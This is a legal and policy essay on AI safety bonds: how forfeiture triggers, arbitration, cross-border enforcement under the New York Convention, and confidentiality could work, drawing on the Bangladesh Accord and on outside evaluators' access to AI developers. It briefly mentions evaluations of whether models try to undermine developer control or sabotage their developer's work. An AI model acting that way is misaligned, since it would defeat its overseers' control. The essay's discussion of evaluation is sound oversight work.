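The Accord was best at finding breaches. By January 2018, its inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and identified over 118,500 hazards, and factories had fixed 83% of those found in the first round. Global Labor Justice, which campaigns for such agreements, reports that deaths from factory fires and building collapses in Bangladesh fell by more than 95% after the Accord began. The two arbitrations can explain only a little of this improvement. Factories also knew that the inspectors would publish their reports and that brands had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to cooperate. A safety bond with no inspectors would copy only the Accord's arbitration process, which its members hardly used.

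Inspection also made the unions' claims much easier to prove, because a neutral engineer had listed the missing fire doors and sprinklers, with a deadline for each, before the dispute. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model card such as xAI's, which reports the developer's own tests.

An inspector for AI would need protections like those of the International Accord's chief safety officers. These officers can't also work for a company, union or factory, and the steering committee may not interfere with their inspections or the publication of their reports. Normally only that committee, which represents both companies and unions, can dismiss them. The AI inspector could also give the developer a list of problems to fix, with a deadline for each, and the bond's terms could make a missed deadline the trigger for forfeiture. An arbitrator would find a missed deadline much easier to judge than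 a breach of a general promise to develop models responsibly.

Good records would not settle every case. A missing fire door showed that a factory was dangerous, but the brand had promised only to require repairs and make them affordable. The unions therefore still needed the brands' internal documents, and both sides submitted expert reports. Similarly, a model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous, but its developer may have run every test it promised. A bond's drafters can reduce this problem by tying forfeiture to an event that outsiders can observe, such as releasing a model before the testers deliver their report, rather than to how hard the developer tried.

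The drafters of a bond must also decide whether the claimant may settle. Accepting $2.3 million made sense for the unions, since the factories needed the money for repairs before the Accord expired. But a developer that expects to settle any claim on its $50 million bond for $5 million will treat it as a $5 million bond. The terms could forbid settlements below, say, half the deposit. The claimant would then have to fight weak cases to the end or drop them, and the developer would have less reason to admit a small breach early.

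## Can the decision be enforced in another country?

A beneficiary that wins its case still has to collect the money. If the whole bond is in escrow, the bank pays when it receives the document specified in the escrow agreement, and the beneficiary may not need a foreign court. But a developer can't use money in escrow, so it may want to deposit only part of a large bond and offer its parent company's promise for the rest. If the parent refuses to pay and keeps its assets abroad, the beneficiary will need a foreign court's help.

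That court is much more likely to enforce an arbitral award than an expert's certificate or a panel's ruling. The United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), known as the New York Convention, obliges member states to enforce foreign awards. No comparable treaty covers the decisions of experts and panels. The convention had 172 member states on September 1, 2026, according to UNCITRAL (2026), the UN commission on international trade law. They include the United States, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Singapore, so most large AI developers probably keep their main assets in member states.

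### What the New York Convention requires

Under Article I, an award is foreign if the arbitrators made it in a different state from the one where the winner wants to enforce it. The parties' nationality doesn't matter. A London award against a Californian developer is foreign in California but not in England. The Convention also covers an award made in the enforcing state if that state doesn't consider it domestic.

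Article I doesn't define an award in any detail, but it covers awards made by "permanent arbitral bodies" as well as those made by arbitrators appointed for a single case. A standing technical panel would qualify as a permanent arbitral body only if it acted as an arbitral body, and most panels don't. The award must also arise from "differences between persons", so a laboratory's routine certificate that nobody has disputed would probably not qualify, even if the laboratory called it an award.

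States can narrow their obligations when they join the Convention. According to *Contracting States*, Antigua and Barbuda applies it only to awards made in other member states, and only to disputes that its own law considers commercial. The United States has made similar declarations. Choosing a seat in a member state meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet for a safety bond, because a victims' fund doesn't trade with the developer. The parties can reduce the risk of failing it by stating in the bond that they regard their relationship as commercial.

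Article II of the New York Convention protects the agreement to arbitrate. If a developer sues in its home court for a ruling that it kept its promise, and the beneficiary invokes a written arbitration clause, the court must send the parties to arbitration unless the clause is void, inoperative or impossible to carry out. The Convention doesn't protect a clause that provides only for expert determination, so a court in a country that doesn't readily enforce such clauses could decide the whole dispute itself.

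To have an award recognised under Articles III and IV, the winner gives the court the award and the arbitration agreement, with translations if necessary. The court must treat the award as binding and may not charge substantially higher fees, or impose substantially heavier conditions, than it would for a domestic award. Pieter Sanders, a Dutch delegate who helped draft the Convention, recalls in the foreword to a handbook for judges by the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA, 2024) that the drafters also removed the requirement to obtain a declaration from the courts of the seat before seeking enforcement abroad.

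UNCITRAL says that some courts accept these documents electronically, while others still require paper. The commission adopted a recommendation on electronic awards in 2026, according to eTrade for all, but courts don't have to follow it. A beneficiary should therefore ask the tribunal for a signed paper original of the award.

A court may refuse to enforce a foreign arbitral award only on the seven grounds in Article V of the New York Convention. The losing party must prove one of the first five, but the court can raise either of the last two itself.

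| Ground for refusal | How it might arise over a safety bond |
|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement is invalid | The person who signed for the parent company had no authority to do so |
| The loser had no proper notice or could not present its case | The tribunal refused to hear the developer's statistician |
| The award goes beyond what the parties agreed to arbitrate | The clause covers only outside testing, but the award also penalises weak security |
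| The tribunal or procedure differed from the parties' agreement | One arbitrator decided a case that required three |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it | An English court annulled the London award |
| The enforcing state's law does not allow arbitration of the subject | The award withdraws a government licence |
| Enforcement would violate the enforcing state's public policy | The forfeiture is an extreme penalty |

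A court can't refuse to enforce an award merely because the tribunal misread a test score, but it can if the tribunal departed from the agreed procedure. Courts disagree about how readily to refuse on this ground. Born and Salas argue that a court should refuse only when the tribunal ignored a clear and significant procedural term, and should defer to the tribunal where the wording is ambiguous. They criticise two Singaporean decisions that rejected the arbitrators' choice of seat under an ambiguous clause.

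This gives drafters another reason to use a standard arbitration clause and put technical detail in the definition of the trigger. If the arbitration clause requires the tribunal to have the model tested with a named version of MASK, and the tribunal uses another version, the developer can argue that the tribunal didn't follow the agreed procedure. If the bond instead defines a breach as a score of 50% or more on that version, the same mistake looks more like an error on the merits, which a foreign court can't correct.

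The last two grounds matter more for a safety bond than for an ordinary sales contract. Most countries let arbitrators decide whether one party owes another money under a contract. They are less likely to let arbitrators impose public penalties, so a tribunal should rule on whether the developer breached the bond and leave any breach of SB 53 to California.

The developer might resist enforcement on public policy grounds, arguing that losing $500 million for a breach that hurt nobody is a penalty and not a fair contractual remedy. English and American courts refuse to enforce some disproportionate penalties in contracts. But courts usually interpret the public policy ground narrowly, so the argument would have a better chance before the tribunal. The drafters could prepare for it by recording why they chose the sum, for example by comparing it with what a developer might gain from releasing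 a model early.

### Collecting on a panel's ruling

If the loser ignores an expert's or panel's decision, the winner has to sue for breach of contract, or start an arbitration if the contract provides for one. A court judgment may be hard to enforce abroad, because no treaty on judgments has nearly as many members as the New York Convention.

Lawyers also disagree about which country's law governs the agreement to use an expert, the expert's procedure, the limits of the expert's authority, and the grounds for challenging the result. Each might fall under a different law, so a bond's terms should specify a single law for all four.

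Litigation in Singapore over an Indonesian pipeline shows how long a second case can take. Perusahaan Gas Negara (PGN), a state-owned gas company, hired a group of contractors called CRW to build a pipeline from South Sumatra to West Java. Their contract was based on a FIDIC form, which required PGN to comply with a dispute board's decision even while disputing it. In November 2008, a one-member board ordered PGN to pay about $17.3 million for extra work. PGN sent a notice of dissatisfaction and refused to pay.

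CRW started an arbitration in which it asked only for an order to pay. It argued that PGN's refusal to pay was a "second dispute", separate from the one about the extra work. A majority of the tribunal agreed and ordered payment in November 2009, but Singapore's High Court annulled the award. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *CRW Joint Operation v PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK* (2011), the High Court judge reasoned that CRW should have taken the second dispute to the board first, and that even if it had, the tribunal could not make the board's decision final without considering whether it was right. The Court of Appeal upheld the annulment.

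CRW began a new arbitration in October 2011. This time it asked the tribunal to decide finally how much PGN owed, and to issue an interim award ordering payment in the meantime. The tribunal granted the interim award in May 2013, and PGN again went to court. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2015), two of the three judges upheld the award. They held that the contract imposed a "distinct contractual obligation" to comply promptly, whatever sum the arbitrators eventually found due. The interim award was final on that obligation even though the tribunal was still considering how much PGN owed.

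By then, six and a half years had passed since the board's ruling. The tribunal had meanwhile rejected two of the nine heads of claim the board had considered, so the ruling that PGN had to pay first and dispute later was partly wrong. PGN also complained that the board had drafted a witness statement for CRW's representative. The tribunal found no bad faith or collusion, but said drafting statements for a party might not have been advisable. Members of a safety bond panel who visit a developer for years should avoid giving that kind of help, since it gives the loser an argument against enforcement.

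The tribunal was seated in Singapore and CRW sought enforcement there, so the courts did not have to apply the New York Convention. Their reasoning supports using an award to enforce a panel's ruling, but judges in another country might not accept that reasoning.

### Turning the decision into an award

UNCITRAL (2024) has published a model contract clause that provides for this second case in advance. Under the clause, a specialist gives a binding ruling within 30 days of accepting the appointment, or 60 in exceptional circumstances. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can start a "compliance arbitration", in which the arbitrator has 30 days to issue an award, extendable to 60.

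The arbitrator decides only whether the loser has complied with the specialist's decision and, if not, orders it to comply. The arbitrator can't review the merits, but may refuse the order if the specialist treated the parties unequally or didn't give one of them a reasonable chance to present its case. Either party can still take the original dispute to full arbitration.

The clause allows seven days to agree on the specialist and seven more to agree on the arbitrator. The process would therefore take about two and a half months, or four and a half with both extensions, plus the time an appointing authority needs if the parties can't agree.

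The law firm HFW's *UNCITRAL publishes a new model clause on adjudication* is probably too optimistic in concluding that the clause "solves the issue of international enforcement". The clause expressly bars the arbitrator from reviewing the merits, which the pipeline contract did not, so it removes the main weakness of CRW's first award. But a foreign court might still doubt that an order to pay is binding if a full arbitration could reverse its effect a year later.

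One drawback, according to HFW, is that the specialist may decide that a dispute is unsuitable for the quick procedure. UNCITRAL's notes give two examples: a dispute that is too complex for the time available and one that is mostly about law. The dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework for GPT-5.3-Codex might well be mostly about law and have to go to full arbitration.

UNCITRAL also intends the clause for long-term contracts outside construction, including financial ones. With a safety bond, however, a victims' fund might again be unable to repay the money if a tribunal later ordered it to. The specialist can require the fund to provide security, but few funds could do so for hundreds of millions of dollars. The parties would do better to keep the money in escrow until the full arbitration ends.

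Another approach is to appoint the expert as an arbitrator, for instance the director of the testing laboratory. The Delaware cases on accountants showed that changing the title isn't enough, so the director would also have to hear both sides before deciding. The director could send the results to both sides, allow two weeks for comments, and then issue a reasoned award. This would still be quick, but an engineer would have to rule on any legal objections the developer's lawyers raised.

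For most bonds, it seems better to keep the laboratory as an expert and add an ordinary arbitration clause for any refusal to pay. The bond would make the certified score binding on the tribunal unless there was fraud or manifest error. The tribunal would hear both sides on everything else, decide whether the score triggered forfeiture, and order payment. The refusal to pay would create the "difference" that Article I requires, and the tribunal would issue a normal award. The seat should be in a country that supports expert determination, because a court elsewhere might annul an award that relied on the laboratory's certificate.

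### The case for a new treaty

A more ambitious solution is a treaty under which courts would directly enforce binding decisions by experts and panels. Companies in industries from oil to telecommunications already use such decisions and have freely agreed to accept the results. With a treaty, the winner would not need to bring a second case, as CRW had to, and could more easily predict what a foreign court would do. Governments have already adopted treaties for arbitral awards and, in 2018, for settlements reached through mediation, so a treaty for experts' decisions would fill a fairly obvious gap.

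The main worry is fairness, because experts may have no legal training, they work quickly, and some legal systems don't require them to be impartial or to hear both sides. A treaty could let courts refuse to enforce decisions that resulted from an unfair procedure. But experts would then have good reason to hold hearings and write long decisions, and the parties would hire more lawyers to attend. Expert determination could become nearly as slow and expensive as arbitration, and there would then be little point in a separate treaty.

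The proposed treaty would cover decisions on fact and law, including panel rulings that bind the parties only until an arbitration ends. It would exclude decisions that merely fill a blank in a contract, on the ground that states are unlikely to give one kind of contract term special protection abroad. This exclusion is a serious problem for safety bonds because it would apply to a laboratory's routine certificates, which may be the best use of an expert.

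Governments have shown little interest in such a treaty. FICA, a dispute-resolution organisation, drafted a more modest model law on commercial adjudication in 2021 and shared it with UNCITRAL, but reports that there was "no support" for developing it. The discussions led to the model clause instead. Even if a treaty were adopted, the countries that matter for AI might take a long time to join it. The United States, China and the United Kingdom have all signed the mediation treaty, but UNCITRAL listed none of them as having ratified it by September 2026. Anyone drafting a safety bond in the next few years should therefore rely on an arbitration clause.

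### Awards within the United States

The New York Convention normally doesn't apply in the United States if the developer, the beneficiary and the money are all there. The Federal Arbitration Act excludes agreements entirely between American citizens from its Convention rules, unless the relationship has a reasonable connection with another country, such as property there. A company counts as American if it is incorporated or has its main place of business in the United States. Choosing London as the seat may therefore not be enough to bring a bond between two American parties under the Convention.

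The Act's ordinary rules let a winner ask a court to confirm a domestic award, which gives it the force of a judgment. In *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the US Supreme Court made it harder to bring these requests in federal court. The request itself must show a basis for federal jurisdiction, such as the parties being citizens of different states with enough money at stake. The court can't base its jurisdiction on a question of federal law in the original dispute.

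If a Californian fund won an award against a Californian developer, it would therefore usually have to go to a state court, even if the bond referred to a federal safety law. State courts enforce awards too, so the ruling is unlikely to stop the fund from collecting, but it lets the developer cause delay by arguing about which court should hear the case. Requests under the Convention don't have this problem, because the Act gives federal courts jurisdiction over them. Whether an award is domestic also depends on where the winner tries to enforce it. An award made in San Francisco between two American companies is foreign in Japan, so the winner can use the Convention there to reach the loser's Japanese assets.

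### A $500 million bond with $100 million in escrow

Suppose a Californian developer with a Japanese parent company posts a $500 million bond in favour of a victims' fund. The developer puts $100 million in escrow with a London bank, and the parent promises to pay the other $400 million. A laboratory then certifies that a released model scored above the limit, so the developer forfeits the full amount under the bond's terms.

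The bank pays the $100 million on the laboratory's certificate, so the fund needs no treaty to collect it. If the parent refuses to pay the rest and the bond provides only for expert determination, the fund must sue for breach of contract. It could sue in Japan, or elsewhere and then ask a Japanese court to recognise the judgment. Either way, the fund would depend on how the court treated the certificate.

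If the bond also provides for arbitration in London, the fund can obtain an award against the parent and take it to a Japanese court, where the parent can raise only the Article V defences. This works only if the parent has agreed to arbitrate. An award against the developer alone doesn't automatically bind its parent, which could still argue that there was no breach. The parent should therefore sign the arbitration clause and accept in its guarantee that any finding against the developer also binds the parent.

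Each percentage point that arbitration adds to the fund's chance of collecting the promised money is worth $4 million, so an arbitration that cost the fund $2 million would pay for itself if it raised that chance by half a percentage point. If the whole $500 million were in escrow, an award would add very little, as long as the bank honoured the certificate.

Delay is also expensive. If the fund had to wait six and a half years, as CRW did for its final judgment, and money earns 5% a year, the value of the parent's promise on the day of the ruling would be

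$400 million / 1.05^6.5 ≈ $291 million,

unless the tribunal or court added interest. The developer and its parent can make similar calculations before they release a model. If they think the fund has only a 50% chance of collecting from the parent, the expected forfeiture is $300 million and not $500 million.

Even an enforceable award is worth little if the parent has become insolvent or moved its assets. A tribunal can order a party to preserve assets during the case, but the Singapore Court of Appeal noted that such orders are not awards under Singapore's arbitration statute, so they may be harder to enforce.

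The fund could avoid both risks by requiring a bank guarantee for the $400 million, payable on the laboratory's certificate. If the bank charged 1% a year, the guarantee would cost $12 million over three years. With a 10% chance of forfeiture, the expected claim on the parent is $40 million, so the guarantee would have to raise the fund's chance of collecting by 30 percentage points to recover its cost. The guarantee might be worthwhile if the parent is financially weak or in a country outside the Convention. For a financially strong parent in a member state, an arbitration clause is probably better, since it costs almost nothing unless the parent refuses to pay.

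## How much of the case should the public see?

Suppose a tribunal finds that the developer released its model before the outside testers had finished, and the bank pays the $50 million to the victims' fund. Under some arbitration rules, the developer's customers and other companies that signed the same bond might never learn of the ruling, or even of the case.

A private forum can keep the hearing, the documents, the award and the existence of the dispute from the public. Arbitration hearings are almost always closed, but that doesn't by itself stop the parties from talking about the case afterwards. Australia's High Court drew this distinction in *Esso v Plowman* (1995). Two energy companies wanted higher prices from public gas and electricity suppliers, and would reveal their cost figures in arbitration only if the suppliers kept them secret, even from the state's energy minister. The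 court held that outsiders had no right to attend the hearing, but that the parties owed no general duty of secrecy.

### What stays secret by default

The main institutions and legal systems have different defaults.

| Rules or law | Must the parties keep the case secret? | Can the award become public? |
|---|---|---|
| LCIA (2020 rules) | Yes, with exceptions for legal duties, legal rights and court proceedings | The LCIA publishes only if the parties and the tribunal consent |
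| ICC | No general duty, but a tribunal can impose one at a party's request | The ICC may publish, normally after two years, unless a party objects |
| AAA-ICDR (2021 international rules) | No general duty; the main duty falls on the arbitrators and the institution | With consent or where the law requires it; the institution may also publish edited awards without names |
| English law | Yes, under an implied duty with exceptions | With consent, or where a court or the interests of justice require it |
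| American law | Only if a contract, a set of rules or an order requires it | Often, once a party files it in court |
| Expert determination | Depends mainly on the contract | Depends mainly on the contract |

English judges developed the implied duty of confidentiality case by case, and Parliament left it to them when it reformed arbitration law in 2025. In *Emmott v Michael Wilson & Partners* (2008), the Court of Appeal allowed disclosure if the parties consent, a court permits it, a party reasonably needs it to protect its legitimate interests, or the interests of justice require it. American courts generally require an actual promise of confidentiality. In *United States v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988), the government sought documents from a subsidiary's ICC arbitration, and the judge refused to protect them because the company could not show that the parties had agreed to keep them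 confidential.

WIPO's rules for expert determination include a duty of confidentiality, but a bond that only names a laboratory may leave both sides unsure whether they can publish the laboratory's certificate.

An arbitration often becomes public when the losing side resists the outcome in court. The Premier League started an arbitration against Manchester City, an English football club, to obtain documents for an investigation into whether the club had broken league rules. The club challenged the arbitration in court and lost, and both sides then asked the judges not to publish the ruling. The Court of Appeal allowed publication in 2021, partly because of the public interest in the allegations.

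A developer that lost a bond case could avoid this kind of exposure by letting the bank pay. Putting the whole deposit in escrow makes the money easy to collect but removes the main reason to go to court. A fully escrowed bond is therefore the safest for the beneficiary, but it is also the most likely to leave a breach secret unless its terms require publication.

### What would be dangerous to publish?

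Some of the evidence in a bond dispute would be dangerous to publish. If testers found that a model could help novices produce a biological weapon, their transcripts might contain the instructions. A description of a security flaw would help attackers until the developer fixed it. Anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Other evidence is sensitive only because competitors could use it. Anthropic gives both reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work, and cites details of computing and training as an example of commercially sensitive information.

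These are good reasons to withhold evidence, but they seldom justify withholding the result. In the example, the award could state that the bond required every tester to report before the release and that two had not. It wouldn't have to reveal anything the testers found. A security flaw becomes much less sensitive once the developer has fixed it, so delaying publication by a few months would often be enough.

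Publicity can also hurt a developer that kept its promise. Newspapers would report a $50 million claim on the day the fund filed it, and might give much less space to its dismissal a year later. This is a reason to keep a claim private until the tribunal has had a chance to dismiss it as plainly without merit, but not a good reason to hide a finding of breach.

### What would the public gain?

The most practical benefit of publication is that other developers would learn what the commitment means. If a tribunal publishes a ruling that testing ends when the testers deliver their findings, every company with the same bond can adjust its release schedule. Otherwise, each company may learn of that interpretation only by forfeiting $50 million.

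Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that standards for safety reviews can't develop if everyone relies on opaque judgment. Companies seldom make structured claims that a reviewer can clearly verify or falsify, and the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A confidential award would also be opaque, because researchers could not check whether the tribunal had understood the evidence or use its reasoning to write a better test.

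Publicity would also add to the penalty. A $50 million forfeiture is about 0.007% of OpenAI's value, at the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives. If a public finding of breach lowered that valuation by 0.1%, the company's owners would lose $730 million, more than 14 times the forfeiture. The effect could be smaller, since investors may not care about a broken testing promise, or much larger if customers or regulators reacted. If the finding were secret, the developer would lose only the $50 million, which a company of that size could treat as a cost of releasing early.

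The safety promise protects the public, but the public isn't a party to the bond. The two sides that agree to a confidentiality clause normally both know the facts it covers. The public doesn't know them and has no say in whether they stay secret.

### Should a private tribunal decide at all?

Some critics of private justice would object even to a published award. They think a judge or regulator who answers to the public should decide whether a company exposed the public to danger. A tribunal can only apply the promise that the parties wrote. If the developer promised too little but kept its promise, the tribunal must find that it complied, and the developer may present the ruling as proof that its model is safe.

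The best reply is that a bond adds a penalty and leaves existing ones in place. A regulator can still fine the developer, and an injured person can still sue. Without the bond, the developer's promise might be unenforceable, because a company's published policy is not usually a contract with the public. This reply seems persuasive for a voluntary bond, but it weakens if governments start accepting bonds in place of regulation or if developers have no real choice about signing.

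The European Union's Court of Justice considered compulsory arbitration in *Royal Football Club Seraing* (August 2025). Seraing, a Belgian club, had sold an investor a share of the economic rights in some of its players. FIFA, football's world governing body, forbids such deals, so it fined the club and barred it from signing players for several transfer periods. FIFA's rules required the club to take its appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland, which largely upheld the penalty. Switzerland's supreme court then rejected a challenge to the award, and the Belgian courts had to decide whether the award prevented the club from arguing that FIFA's ban on such deals violated EU law.

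The Court of Justice ruled that a court in a member state must be able to review in depth whether such an arbitration award is consistent with EU public policy, which includes the rules on competition and free movement. The Swiss court's review was not enough, since that court can't refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The judges stressed that FIFA had in effect imposed arbitration on the club, which could not play professional football without accepting it.

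A developer that freely signs a bond is in a different position, so the ruling probably doesn't threaten most of the designs discussed here. It would matter more if a developer had to post a bond and arbitrate abroad to join an industry body or gain access to the European market. The drafters of such a scheme should choose a seat inside the EU, where a court could refer questions to the Court of Justice.

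The ruling doesn't fully answer the objection, because it guarantees that a court can review certain legal questions but doesn't guarantee a public trial of the facts. A bond's drafters can partly make up for this by providing for awards to be published and by stating in the bond that a ruling of no breach is not a finding that the model is safe.

### How to publish part of a case

Arbitrations between foreign investors and governments have used a more open procedure for over a decade. Under UNCITRAL's *Rules on Transparency* (2014), the public learns at the start who the parties are and which treaty the case concerns. A public registry then posts the main written arguments, the tribunal's orders and the award. Hearings are open, and outsiders can ask to submit their views.

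The rules protect confidential business information, and a state need not release anything if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests. The tribunal decides what else is confidential after consulting the parties. If it rejects a request to redact a document, the party that submitted the document may withdraw all or part of it from the record. This right protects secrets, but a safety bond should limit it, because a developer that had to produce its release logs could otherwise withdraw them once the tribunal decided to make them public. The tribunal should be able to keep the logs as evidence and, if necessary, publish only a summary.

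The transparency rules apply automatically only to some cases under investment treaties, but parties to other disputes can adopt them. The *Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration* (2019) adapt them to disputes between companies and people harmed by business activity, and add protection for witnesses who may face retaliation. The Hague Rules are probably the better starting point for a safety bond, since an important witness may be an employee of the developer.

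In the Bangladesh Accord cases, the tribunal made the existence of the cases and its main orders public but withheld the brands' names. Anonymity would work less well in AI. The Accord had more than 200 brands, so withholding the names cast only a little suspicion on each. If five developers had posted the same bond and an award described "a developer of general-purpose models", commentators would probably identify the developer from the release date, or else suspect the four companies that had kept their promises as well.

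A workable clause might keep a claim private for the first 60 days and then publish the names of the parties and a summary. At the end, the tribunal would publish the award with its reasons, the sum forfeited and the version of the commitment it applied. The developer could ask for redactions, but the tribunal would decide on them, describe in general terms what it had removed, and set a date to reconsider redactions of material that might become harmless to publish. The parties would also have to publish the main terms of any settlement. Otherwise, a developer could avoid disclosure by settling just before the award.

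### What AI developers let outsiders publish

Several AI developers already show outside reviewers confidential evidence and control part of what the reviewers publish. A developer might demand similar terms in a bond dispute, although the existing reviews don't determine who gets a deposit.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing a 2025 review. The review examined OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for dangerous uses. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model's capabilities as "High", the class at issue in the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but didn't share them. METR had also mentioned differences on this subject between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked it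 to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR reports that its conclusions did not change. But in a bond dispute, an unpublished threshold or an earlier draft might be the best evidence of what the commitment meant.

The terms have since become more open. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff work on site and that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic also lists independence as a requirement, so evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

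Anthropic can still require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes these as covering certain sensitive findings. The terms for METR's first report from inside the company sound much broader, since they allowed Anthropic to redact "any non-public information".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential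 information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that these redactions had been made, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Suppose a bond had required forfeiture if Anthropic's rate of improvement reached twice its earlier level. METR's main estimate was about twice, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public figures therefore couldn't establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, and the redacted evidence might not have done so either, since METR considered much of it open to several interpretations. Readers of a safety report can accept that uncertainty, but a tribunal that had to award or refuse $50 million would need to see all the evidence, and would then have trouble explaining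 its decision without disclosing it.

Redactions don't always matter much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has still criticized Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, it published a review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support part of its February risk report, and noted that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe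 from the model automating research was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the report. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bond could attach financial consequences to an evaluator's finding, but the developer would then have more reason to influence the evaluator, and the beneficiary would have more reason to worry about the evaluator's social ties to the developer's staff.

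### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study AI behaviour, and with Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. A team of six from Apollo has four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developer's control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, a role that Mowshowitz compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

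Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI must also approve the individual assessors, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures, "cool off periods" and delays before publication.

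Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction would be a serious problem for a bond that covered internal use, because an assessor could find a breach and be unable to report it publicly.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better in that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. They are worse in that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example of unfinished testing, an engineer might tell an assessor that everyone knew two testers were still working. If OpenAI were the developer and declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and how the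 refusal limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

An assessor who disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions first goes to a contact person at the company. Transluce can then take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives its full, unredacted report. This is a sensible internal check, since someone besides the managers under review will see the evidence. But the committee is not a neutral forum, because it belongs to OpenAI's parent foundation, which a damaging report would also hurt.

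Many outside researchers consider the assessors' access to OpenAI inadequate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

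By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell which side was right, though a neutral adjudicator could decide by reading the agreement.

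These arrangements suggest two terms for a bond. The developer should agree in advance that any outside assessor may give the adjudicator a full report and testify about it, whatever the assessor's own contract provides. The adjudicator should also decide which parts to publish. METR (2026) did something similar, without the power to decide, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR received the unredacted text and assessed how much Anthropic had withheld and whether the stated reasons were sound. A tribunal could ask the same questions and order the developer to restore a redacted passage.

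### Duties that a confidentiality clause can't remove

Developers must report some facts to the authorities whatever the bond requires. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The LCIA's rules expressly allow disclosures that the law requires, and no arbitration clause could validly forbid them.

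But these laws wouldn't make most bond disputes public. SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly, as events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Releasing a model while two testers are still writing up their results would probably not qualify. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the state may know about an incident for months before the public does.

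SB 53's rule that large developers publish their safety frameworks is more useful, because it puts the commitment itself on record. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose. A developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A tribunal could demand that version if the parties disagreed about what the developer had promised.

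SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on catastrophic risks from reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* also recognises that employees may report to government agencies. But SB 53 does not list victims' funds or arbitrators, so an engineer who gave either of them the release logs might have no protection under this law.

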